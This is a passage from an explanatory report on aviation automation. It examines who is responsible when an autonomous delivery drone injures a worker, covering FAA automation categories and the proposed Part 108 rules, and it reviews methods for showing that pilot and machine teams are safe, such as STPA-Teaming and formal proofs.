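Elish and the defenders of the single accountable person disagree less than they seem to. An airline captain has one aircraft, working controls and a colleague who is also watching the aircraft. Making one person accountable has a good record under those conditions, and Elish describes what happens when someone has the captain's responsibility but not the captain's conditions. The record of airline captains is therefore weak evidence that one person should answer for ten drones.

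### Move responsibility to the designer, task by task

A second approach is to divide responsibility by task instead of holding one person responsible for everything. The FAA's 2025 framework says that designers automate particular tasks, not whole aircraft, and that "autonomous aircraft" is too broad a term to be useful in setting requirements. A drone might hold its height autonomously while a person still has to supervise its choice of landing site. Under the framework's four categories, responsibility can therefore differ from task to task.

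For the landing at the clinic, the category determines what the operator should have been doing. The last column is an inference from the FAA's definitions:

| Category | The operator's part in the landing | What the manufacturer has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Lands the drone, with help from the automation | The help, such as an accurate height reading |
| Supervised | Monitors the landing, and corrects it or takes over if necessary | Displays and controls that let her do so in time |
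| Alternative | Nothing while the automation is working, but she lands the drone in conditions it cannot handle | Recognising those conditions and handing over early enough |
| Autonomous | Nothing, and she has no means of landing it | Correct behaviour in every possible condition, including wet metal |

If the manufacturer classed the landing as supervised, someone should have been monitoring it throughout. The company could not then expect one operator to oversee ten drones whose landings overlap. Because the label describes a single drone, a regulator would have to add up the monitoring needed for all the drones and check whether one person could do it.

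Under the alternative category, the operator did nothing wrong by attending to the drone with the lost link. She had to land the drone by the clinic only if the automation could not, and it gave her no warning that it couldn't. A pilot in command of an airliner could be in the same position. The pilot may stop watching a task while alternative automation performs it, but remains in command when the automation reaches a condition it cannot handle. The FAA's definition sets no minimum warning time, so a manufacturer could meet it with a system that hands over control four metres above the ground.

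Autonomous automation is harder to reconcile with Pritchett's rule, because the pilot cannot revoke its authority during the task. Such automation has to cope with every possible condition, so by choosing this category the manufacturer also took responsibility for unforeseen ones. It could not excuse the accident by saying that nobody had foreseen how wet metal would affect the sensor.

The pilot would still be legally in command, because the framework is a set of principles that leaves section 91.3 unchanged, and the FAA prefers to work within existing regulations where it can. But for an autonomous task, being in command can only mean making the decisions around it, such as whether to send the drone to the clinic, or whether to fly after a warning that a sensor is unreliable. It would be reasonable to hold the operator responsible for those decisions, but not for the last four metres.

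The FAA acknowledges that it has not fully resolved these issues. It notes that once a task is autonomous, unforeseen situations become difficult or impossible for the pilot to manage. It also has no method for deciding which knowledge and skills such a pilot no longer needs.

Modern aircraft also depend on equipment that their manufacturers may not have made. Suppose the software had relied on an outside supplier's map of landing pads, which listed the clinic's pad as concrete. The supplier, the sensor maker and the drone manufacturer could all blame each other. The FAA wants to prevent this by making one system integrator responsible for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and outside services. This applies the idea of a single accountable party to design, when that party has months to find the problem.

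### Move responsibility to the operating company

Under the third answer, the company is responsible because it, not the manufacturer, chose the clinic's pad and decided that one person should watch ten drones.

Blanks and colleagues give the fullest argument for this. They define authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to complete an assigned task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what was done. Under these definitions, a company can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but not accountability. Pritchett agrees that accountability cannot pass to a machine, though she calls it "responsibility". Unlike her, they place it mainly with the company rather than the pilot.

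The paper bases its approach on outsourced maintenance. An airline can pay another firm to overhaul an engine, but must still ensure that the work meets the airline's approved procedures. Similarly, a company that buys landing software would be responsible for how the software lands its drones, since the company chose, configured and maintains the system. Two of the paper's contributors work for Wing, a drone delivery company, and Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi. They deserve credit for not trying to pass the responsibility to somebody else, though their industry also needs an answer that regulators will accept for aircraft without pilots.

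The comparison with maintenance is useful but imperfect. An airline can inspect an overhauled engine before it flies, whereas landing software makes its decision in the air, perhaps in conditions it has never encountered. To address this, Blanks and colleagues say the company would need a way to oversee and guide the automation, some insight into how it makes decisions, and settings that the company can adjust to match its own procedures. They expect the manufacturer to define the limits of what the automation can do.

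In the drone case, the company might have wanted a setting that prevents landing when the height sensors disagree. If the manufacturer offered one and the company left it off, the company is clearly at fault. If the manufacturer sealed the software, the company is in much the same position as the user in Woods's double bind, who can accept or reject a machine's answer but cannot change how the machine reaches it.

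Blanks and colleagues also raise a harder question about emergencies. A company could decide in advance what its drones should do, for example by telling them to land outside their approved area if the battery is failing. This might count as exercising command, but not at the moment of the emergency, and Blanks and colleagues leave open whether that is good enough. They also ask how command changes when one pilot is responsible for several flights. With ten drones, deciding in advance may be the only practical option, because two emergencies could happen at once.

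#### Part 108

The FAA has proposed making companies responsible for complying with the rules when their drones fly beyond the operator's sight, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The present rules for small drones, Part 107, put all of the responsibility on the individual pilot, even one flying for a company, according to DRONELIFE. Waivers for a whole company's flights had to be in one person's name. The proposed rules, Part 108, were published on 7 August 2025 and would cover flights at or below 400 feet, including deliveries and crop spraying, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load.

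The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions, neither of which would require a pilot certificate:

- **Operations supervisor:** responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including making sure that staff have the right training.
- **Flight coordinator:** directly oversees the drones in flight and intervenes if necessary.

The FAA calls its proposal a "corporate responsibility model" in an explanation quoted by DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). The agency says the shift from human to system control of the aircraft justifies moving some responsibilities from individuals to organisations. Yet it also describes the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the operation of all the company's drones. This wording is almost identical to section 91.3, but it covers a whole fleet and applies to a person who may not be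 flying any of the drones.

The proposal therefore keeps a single accountable person but moves the role away from the controls. This could match responsibility to power better, because a supervisor can hire more coordinators, stop deliveries to a particular pad or ground the fleet, and the coordinator watching ten drones probably cannot. But a supervisor who needs a director's permission to ground anything would have final authority in name only, and could end up in the moral crumple zone in place of the coordinator.

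DroneXL reports that the proposal would rule out joysticks, throttles and other means of flying the drone by hand. Coordinators would instead use buttons or touchscreens to give simple commands, such as a change of height or heading. They would need five hours' experience on the model within the previous 12 months, and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

The ban on manual control was among the main objections in the more than 3,000 public comments on the proposal. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), commenters argued that the ban would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* similarly criticizes the proposal for overlooking human–machine teaming, giving the example of a drone that searches a wildfire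 in a set pattern while a person adjusts its flight as the ground crew's needs change.

That objection is convincing for one skilled pilot with one drone over a fire, but less so for the clinic, where a joystick would not have helped someone looking at another drone. If she had noticed the problem, a command to climb would have been enough, and the proposed controls seem to allow that.

The number of drones per coordinator matters more, and the proposal offers some protection there. A company could not give a coordinator more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The FAA would also judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. A company that wanted ten drones per coordinator would have to show that this ratio still works when one drone loses its link while another is landing. If the delivery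 company had never tested that combination, it would be hard to argue that the accident was the coordinator's fault.

A company may not need a coordinator. The fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two positions that certified companies would have to fill, but DroneXL says a company would need one only if the manufacturer's operating instructions required it. If DroneXL is right, the manufacturer would decide, with the FAA's approval, whether anyone has to watch its drones. The company would then be responsible for an arrangement that the manufacturer had largely determined.

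None of this is law yet, and the staff roles could still change in the final rule, which has a legal deadline of 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that since 10 July the rule had been with the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The FAA took further comments in early 2026 on which aircraft must give way and how they make their positions known, but not on who is responsible.

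### Hold the machine accountable

Almost nobody in aviation wants to grant AI devices legal personhood, which some legal writers have suggested so that the devices could be liable for the harm they cause. The FAA advises against personifying machines partly to prevent this, and Blanks and colleagues limit accountability to people and their organisations.

Holding landing software itself responsible would do very little. An authority can take away a pilot's licence, which ends the pilot's career and gives other pilots a reason to be careful. Withdrawing approval from the software would protect people on the ground, but the manufacturer and the companies using it would bear the loss, because the software has no career or money to lose. If the law made the software pay damages, one of those companies would have to fund or insure it.

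*Forms of Robot Liability* reaches a similar conclusion about criminal law. It argues that punishing robots is currently neither coherent nor practical, but that the law could extend a corporation's responsibility to cover harm by robots that it controls and that operate for its benefit. The delivery company would then be responsible. This would also close what lawyers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm that no individual intended or could have prevented.

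More capable machines would not obviously change this. A drone that could explain its decision, admit the error and land differently next time would be very useful to investigators, but the injured worker would still need somebody to pay for the treatment, and the public would still need somebody with the power to stop the flights.

Making the machine accountable could also do harm. A company that can say its software has accepted responsibility has less reason to examine its own decisions about staffing and landing sites. This would be the reverse of Elish's problem, since blaming the machine would protect the people who deployed it.

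### Who could have prevented the injury?

The three workable answers each identify a party that could have prevented the injury, but at different times:

| When | Who could have acted | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| During design | The manufacturer | Software that stops the descent when the height sensors disagree |
| Before the first delivery to the clinic | The company | A trial landing on the pad in wet weather, and a rule keeping people clear of it |
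| When planning the shift | The company's supervisor | Fewer drones per operator, or landings spaced apart |
| In the last six seconds | The operator | The command to climb, if she had seen the warning |

Responsibility matches the work reasonably well if each party answers for its own row. The operator's share depends on the rows above hers. If she had been watching one drone and ignored a loud alarm, most people would hold her responsible. With ten drones and a warning in small type, her share is close to nothing, even though she was the last person who could have stopped the descent.

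Defenders of the single accountable person are right to worry that dividing responsibility this way lets each party blame the other. The manufacturer may say that the company should have tested the pad, while the company says that the manufacturer should have warned it about wet metal. The clinic worker should not have to wait for them to agree. The company could compensate the worker at once and then recover part of the money from the manufacturer. The worker would have one party to deal with, and the manufacturer would still have a financial reason to fix the software.

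One person also needs the power to decide that afternoon whether the other nine drones should keep flying, and the operations supervisor is the obvious choice. Other companies may be using the same software over wet metal pads. The supervisor may not know who they are, but the manufacturer does, so it has to be responsible for warning them.

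## Can a human–machine team be shown to be safe before it flies?

Before a human–machine team flies, engineers can show that the equipment rarely fails, and that the aircraft stays safe if the pilot and the machine behave as the designers expect. It is much harder to show that real pilots will behave that way, and impossible to show that nobody has overlooked a hazard. *Safety assurance* is the evidence and analysis that show a regulator a system is acceptably safe. Existing methods for producing it work better for a pilot who uses equipment than for a pilot and a machine that share decisions.

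### What the rules assume about crews

A manufacturer needs a type certificate before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft. It agrees with the regulator on which rules apply, then must show that the design complies with them. For airliners, two sections of Part 25 of the US regulations matter most to the crew's role.

Section 25.1309 requires designers to limit how often equipment gets into a state that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and to alert the crew to such failures so that they can act. Under Section 25.1302, equipment the crew use must have clear, accessible controls and displays, behave predictably, and let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". As far as practicable, it must also let a skilled crew manage the errors that foreseeable use will produce.

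Manufacturers can show compliance with section 25.1309 by following two standards from SAE International. ARP4754B covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. Analysts list what the aircraft has to do, such as slow down, and ask what would happen if each function failed. The answers lead to safety requirements, which engineers assign to individual systems and then to hardware and software. For each failure, the analysts also record how they expect the crew to respond. Neogi and colleagues note that a separate human-factors team does the analysis supporting those expected responses.

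A single assumption about the crew in a safety analysis can matter as much as the reliability of the equipment. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in every 100,000 flight hours, and the analysts assume every crew will handle it correctly. By their calculation, the fault never destroys an aircraft. If one crew in ten handles it wrongly, the fault destroys one aircraft every million flight hours.

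All these requirements are based on the assumption that the aircraft is the pilot's tool, with equipment that alerts the crew to problems so that they can correct them. A virtual co-pilot that takes over from an unresponsive pilot fits this assumption badly, because the machine has to detect a failure in the person. Analysts would have to describe how the machine responds to the pilot as carefully as they describe how the pilot responds to the machine.

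The standards' use of the word "hazard" is also a problem. ARP4761A defines it as a condition, arising from failures, external events or errors, "where safety is potentially affected". In slides accompanying their paper, Neogi and colleagues object that this definition covers improving weather, which affects safety for the better, and Martians attacking with ray guns. They want engineers to concentrate on dangerous states of the system they are designing, such as an exposed high-voltage part, rather than on what the designer can't control, such as where somebody puts a hand.

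What a safety analysis of a human–machine team covers depends on what counts as part of the design. If the design is only the machine, the analysis leaves out a pilot's mistaken belief about who is flying. If it also includes the displays, procedures and training, the designer has to prevent cases where the pilot believes the machine is flying while the machine is set to leave control to the pilot.

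### After the 737 MAX

Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS had gone through a process of this kind. After the two accidents, airworthiness authorities asked two SAE committees, S-18 (development assurance) and G-10 (human factors), to address human considerations in aircraft development and safety assessment. An S-18 subcommittee began drafting reports on how specialists in the two fields should work together, starting with the analysis of functions and their failures. One report, AIR7127, *Human Considerations in Functional Hazard Assessments*, was still a draft in 2024.

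Manufacturers were still checking their assumptions about crews through internal processes in May 2025, according to Neogi and colleagues. The industry had no well-established document on how to validate those assumptions or how much justification each needed. Two manufacturers could therefore make the same claim about a pilot's reaction, one after testing thirty pilots in a simulator and the other after asking two of its own test pilots.

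Better evidence for each assumption would make the existing method more reliable. But the method starts from the failure of functions, and a team can end up in a dangerous situation even when every part of it is working.

### Unsafe combinations of actions

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that assumes accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed. In the Überlingen collision, for instance, both collision avoidance units gave their crews the correct instruction.

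STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the operation, and what feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a person or a machine. The analysts then take every command in the diagram and ask when it could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) lists four ways:

- A controller gives the command in the wrong situation.
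- No controller gives it when the situation requires it.
- The command comes too early or too late.
- A continuous command lasts too long or stops too soon.

Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, give the example of a person who supervises a fleet of drones and approves a plan too late for it to serve the mission. One possible cause is that the planning software revises the plan so often that the operator always has a new version to review. Replacing the operator or repairing the software would not help, because neither has failed.

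That example concerns one controller's command. Kopeikin, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extended the method to several controllers at once and called the result STPA-Teaming. It begins with nine ways in which controllers interact when they work together. The explanations and examples in this table are simplified illustrations:

| Dynamic | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
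| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have matching pictures of the situation | Pilot and software have the same landing pad in mind |
| Lateral coordination | Controllers at the same level coordinate | Two TCAS units settle which aircraft climbs |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers complete each other's control | The pilot steers while software calls out the height |
| Shared authority | More than one can command the same thing | First officer and autopilot both move the nose at Nagoya |
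| Transfer of authority | One hands a task to another | "You have control" |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes | Software may abandon a landing only below a certain height |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | A captain returns from rest and takes charge |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | A pilot on the ground joins a flight in difficulty |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers change | A drone loses its radio link |

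Kopeikin and colleagues looked for these dynamics in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, ranging from drone light shows and formation flying to NASA's ground station for airliners with one pilot. They found systems designed to use each dynamic, and the systems not yet in service tended to have more of them. They warn that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. They found most of the examples while reading about teaming, so ambitious proposals are probably overrepresented. The finding still gives regulators a reason to want a way to analyse these dynamics before the proposals become applications for approval.

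#### A person on the landing pad

An invented rooftop landing shows how the search for unsafe combinations works. The pilot and an automated co-pilot can each command the aircraft to descend or to climb away. Each can give either command, both or neither, which makes four possibilities for each and 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. An analyst can dismiss some of these quickly, such as a pilot commanding a descent and a climb at once. Now someone walks onto the landing pad. Four of the remaining combinations are enough to show the problem:

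| Pilot commands | Co-pilot commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Nothing | Safe, if the air above is clear |
| Nothing | Climb | Safe, if the air above is clear |
| Nothing | Descent | Unsafe, because neither abandons the landing |
| Climb | Descent | Unsafe, because the commands conflict |

The analyst next uses the nine dynamics as prompts to ask how the situation in the third row could come about. Perhaps the pilot has seen the person but expects the co-pilot to abandon the landing, as it did in training. The co-pilot's camera has detected the person too, but its software leaves that decision to the pilot below 30 metres. Both have the necessary information, and each is following the procedure as trained or programmed. The designer could respond by letting either of them abandon the landing at any height, and by showing the pilot what the co-pilot is about to do.

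Ordinary STPA would also have found that it is unsafe for a co-pilot to keep descending towards a person. But an analyst studying the co-pilot alone might have looked for the cause only in its camera. Studying the human and the co-pilot together gives the analyst a reason to look at how they divide authority.

With two controllers and two commands, timing adds eight more patterns. In one of them, the pilot starts to climb before the co-pilot stops descending. A one-second overlap may be harmless at 100 metres and serious at three metres.

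With *n* controllers that can each give *m* commands, there are 2 to the power of *n × m* combinations, before counting timing patterns. Three controllers with four commands each produce 4,096. Because the number grows so quickly, Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm that works with more abstract groups of commands and automates part of the search.

Kopeikin (2024) applied STPA-Teaming to crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, though a second look at a complicated system will often turn up something new whatever the method. A stronger test would give two groups of analysts the same system and the same number of weeks, but different methods. Neogi and colleagues add that analysts still rely on rules of thumb to find new scenarios.

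The method also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe combination will occur, so it cannot by itself show that a design meets the limits in section 25.1309. And it depends on an analyst thinking of the situation, so the table may look safe if nobody considers people on the pad.

### Proving what the team will do

Collins Aerospace, with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology, tried to prove that a pilot and an automated co-pilot would together meet written safety requirements. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, describes the work, which had three parts:

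1. The researchers built a model of the whole team, including the pilot, and specified what each member had to do.
2. They used software to check that the team would be safe if every member did its part, then introduced faults such as a pilot who responds late.
3. They translated the co-pilot's program into a mathematical form and used a model checker, which searches the states that a model can reach, to prove that the co-pilot met its own requirements.

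The second step uses a form of contract, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others behave as assumed. Suppose an aircraft close to the ground can tolerate a false position reading for six seconds. The co-pilot guarantees a warning within one second, and the analysts assume that the pilot responds within three seconds of the warning. The total is at most four seconds, so the team meets the requirement. If the pilot takes seven seconds, the team fails to meet it, and the analysis shows this before anyone has built the aircraft.

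A proof covers every case in the model, including awkward sequences that a tester might never try, whereas a simulator trial of the same failure covers only the flights that pilots make. Neogi and colleagues report that keeping the requirements and assumptions in one place also helped the researchers catch conflicting assumptions as they changed the roles of pilot and machine.

The researchers worked through two scenarios, an unreliable sensor and an abandoned landing, and ran a prototype co-pilot in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609 tiltrotor. However, the three-second pilot response in a contract of this kind is an assumption, as were Boeing's expectations of 737 MAX pilots. The response time has to be tested with pilots, because mathematics can only show what follows from assuming it.

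Keeping everything in one model also means that a mistake in it can spread to everything engineers derive from it. For this reason, Neogi and colleagues warn in their slides against treating such a model as a "single source of truth". For example, a wrong assumption about the landing gear could end up in the software, the test plan and the safety assessment, and comparing them would not reveal it.

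#### The co-pilot that learned when to warn

The Collins researchers also gave the co-pilot a learning function. During a landing, it compared position information from satellite navigation, a laser sensor and motion sensors, and learned how large an error had to be before the pilot wanted an alert. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards. The pilot's reaction to an alert served as the reward.

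Neogi and colleagues had to decide when the co-pilot had learned enough, and they call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science". They ran 50 trials with scripted pilot responses and tracked the values the program used to choose between giving an alert and staying silent. After about 35 trials, the value for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the value for staying silent near −1.60. But the result was sensitive to the starting values, and a different rule of thumb could have produced a different final threshold.

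Such differences could cause problems for an airline, because two aircraft of the same type might warn at different errors. A pilot who moved from one to the other could take silence to mean that the position was accurate. The program gave fewer false alarms when the researchers let it learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight, which makes it more useful but gives the next pilot more thresholds to learn.

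Davis reports that the researchers proved each requirement again with the learning function in place. This is an achievement, since critics might reasonably have expected learning to make proof impossible. But the proofs don't show that the pilot's preferred threshold is safe. A pilot who finds alerts irritating on gusty days may train the co-pilot not to warn when the error is real. A designer could limit the damage by setting an error size above which the co-pilot always warns.

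Graydon and colleagues want further research into assuring both the "correctness and innocuity" (harmlessness) of AI components. The distinction is useful because an AI co-pilot could learn a pilot's preference correctly and still make the landing more dangerous.

### Scenarios missing from the model

Iowa State University researchers, led by Cody Fleming, worked on a weakness that affects any proof based on a model. If the model leaves out a dangerous scenario, the proof says nothing about it, however sound the mathematics. Their method, STPA+, examines the design before the proof begins and looks for three sources of omission. The examples are again from the invented rooftop landing:

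| Source of omission | Example |
|---|---|
| A wrongly defined safety constraint | The model forbids landing on an occupied pad, but allows a descent to one metre above it |
| A badly constrained process model, meaning a controller's picture of what it controls | The software can conclude that the aircraft has landed while it is still in the air |
| An inadequately designed controller | The software detects the person but has no command for stopping the descent |

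The second example resembles the drone that stopped its rotors four metres above a wet metal pad. An analyst who had never heard of reflections from wet metal could still have asked what would happen if the software wrongly registered a landing. The answer might have led engineers to require that both height sensors agree before the rotors stop, which would have prevented the accident. Engineers who foresee an effect can therefore sometimes protect people from it without foreseeing its cause.

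Neogi and colleagues say that STPA+ is meant to supply an adequate model for the proof, but they don't report testing how many omissions it finds. Such a test would be hard to design for unforeseen events, because researchers can plant only omissions they have thought of.

### Hazards that nobody foresees

According to Neogi and colleagues, no design assurance process will identify all the hazards in a complex system operating in a changing environment. They borrow the phrase "predictably unavoidable" for the hazards that remain. Designers know some hazards will remain, so they can prepare for recovery without knowing what will go wrong.

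Today, people provide most of that recovery, and none of the three methods can measure how much a new design would reduce their ability to improvise. Neogi and colleagues think researchers need to establish what people contribute to safety before designers change the system, because otherwise nobody can predict the effect.

Equipment can also provide some protection. Two computers running the same program may both fail on the same unexpected input, while a simpler backup of a different design may keep working. The NASA researchers advise in their slides that "design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive." They want any unusual flight control system to have another means of recovery or controlled descent, even if it does less than the main system. A backup that can only hold the aircraft level and descend slowly could still get the passengers down after a fault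 that no analyst had imagined.

### EASA's human-factors evidence

The three subjects of EASA's first AI proposal are human factors, AI assurance and ethics, according to Ryan. A manufacturer would therefore have to address how people work with a system as well as how accurate its software is. But the second proposal is still to come, so a company developing a cockpit assistant cannot yet know exactly which trials, with how many pilots, will satisfy the agency.

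EASA's classes suggest how the evidence ought to differ between systems. For an assistant that recommends an airport, a trial should include bad recommendations and record how many the crews reject. For a machine that acts under the pilot's direction, the trial should also measure whether pilots can override an action in time. For a collaborator, the important test comes just after a task has passed between the pilot and the machine, when researchers could pause the simulator and ask the pilot, "Who is controlling the speed now?"

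The June 2026 concept paper extends EASA's work to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols. The Collins co-pilot learns preferences among rules, so it would probably involve both. The paper also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Where there is no user, there can be no user trials, so the case for safety has to rest on the machine and on the organisation operating it.

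### What operators can find out in service

Airlines and other operators already use safety management systems, which ICAO requires, to look for hazards after approval. These systems combine a safety policy, risk management, continuing checks on whether the controls work, and training and communication. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026) argue in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* that such systems largely assumed predictable equipment and clearly defined human responsibility. They want operators to also look for hazards such as excessive reliance on a machine's advice, gradual loss of accuracy, skewed data and confusion over who decides.

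They also suggest watching for early signs of trouble, including changes in how often crews override or disagree with the machine. This is sensible, but the override rate is easy to misread. Suppose a diversion assistant gives five bad recommendations in every hundred. In January, crews override eight, including all five bad ones. By June, they override three, two of them bad. The falling rate looks like growing confidence in a good product, but three bad recommendations in every hundred now get through. The airline would discover this only if someone reviewed a sample of the accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones.

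Ziakkas and colleagues base their proposals on published research, regulations and examples from airlines, and did not test whether the proposed indicators predict accidents. They still have a practical reason to emphasize reporting. A pilot who sees a strange recommendation as a computer problem may tell a technician, or nobody, and the safety department will never hear of it.

An operator's safety management cannot make up for a poor design, because it relies partly on lessons from people who have already faced the hazard. How many people should face it, and in which operations, is a separate decision.

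### Where to fly first

Neogi and colleagues propose introducing new human–machine arrangements in stages, starting with work of clear public benefit, such as firefighting in wildfires or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk have the most to gain. Someone stranded by a flood may reasonably accept a risk that a commuter would not. They describe the stages as "progressively more risk-tolerant", but their argument only makes sense if the most risk-tolerant operations come first. Their discussion of operators who control several drones does follow that order, moving from simple, low-risk operations to more complex ones. The FAA already approves some of these operations case by case.

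Early flights can reveal surprises, but they provide weak evidence that accidents are rare. If an operator completes 3,000 flights without an accident, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the accident rate is below about one in 1,000 flights. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million accident-free flights, all in similar conditions. Conditions in hurricane relief and a city air taxi service differ considerably. Relief pilots may be unusually skilled and may land in open fields, while an air taxi pilot lands on the same crowded rooftop forty times a week.

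Neogi and colleagues therefore want operators to plan their data collection so that they can detect trouble before it causes even a near miss. For the rooftop aircraft, the operator could record every landing on which the pilot and the co-pilot gave conflicting commands, however briefly. The operator and the regulator should also agree before the first flight how many such conflicts would stop the move to the next stage, because agreeing will be harder once the company has sold tickets.
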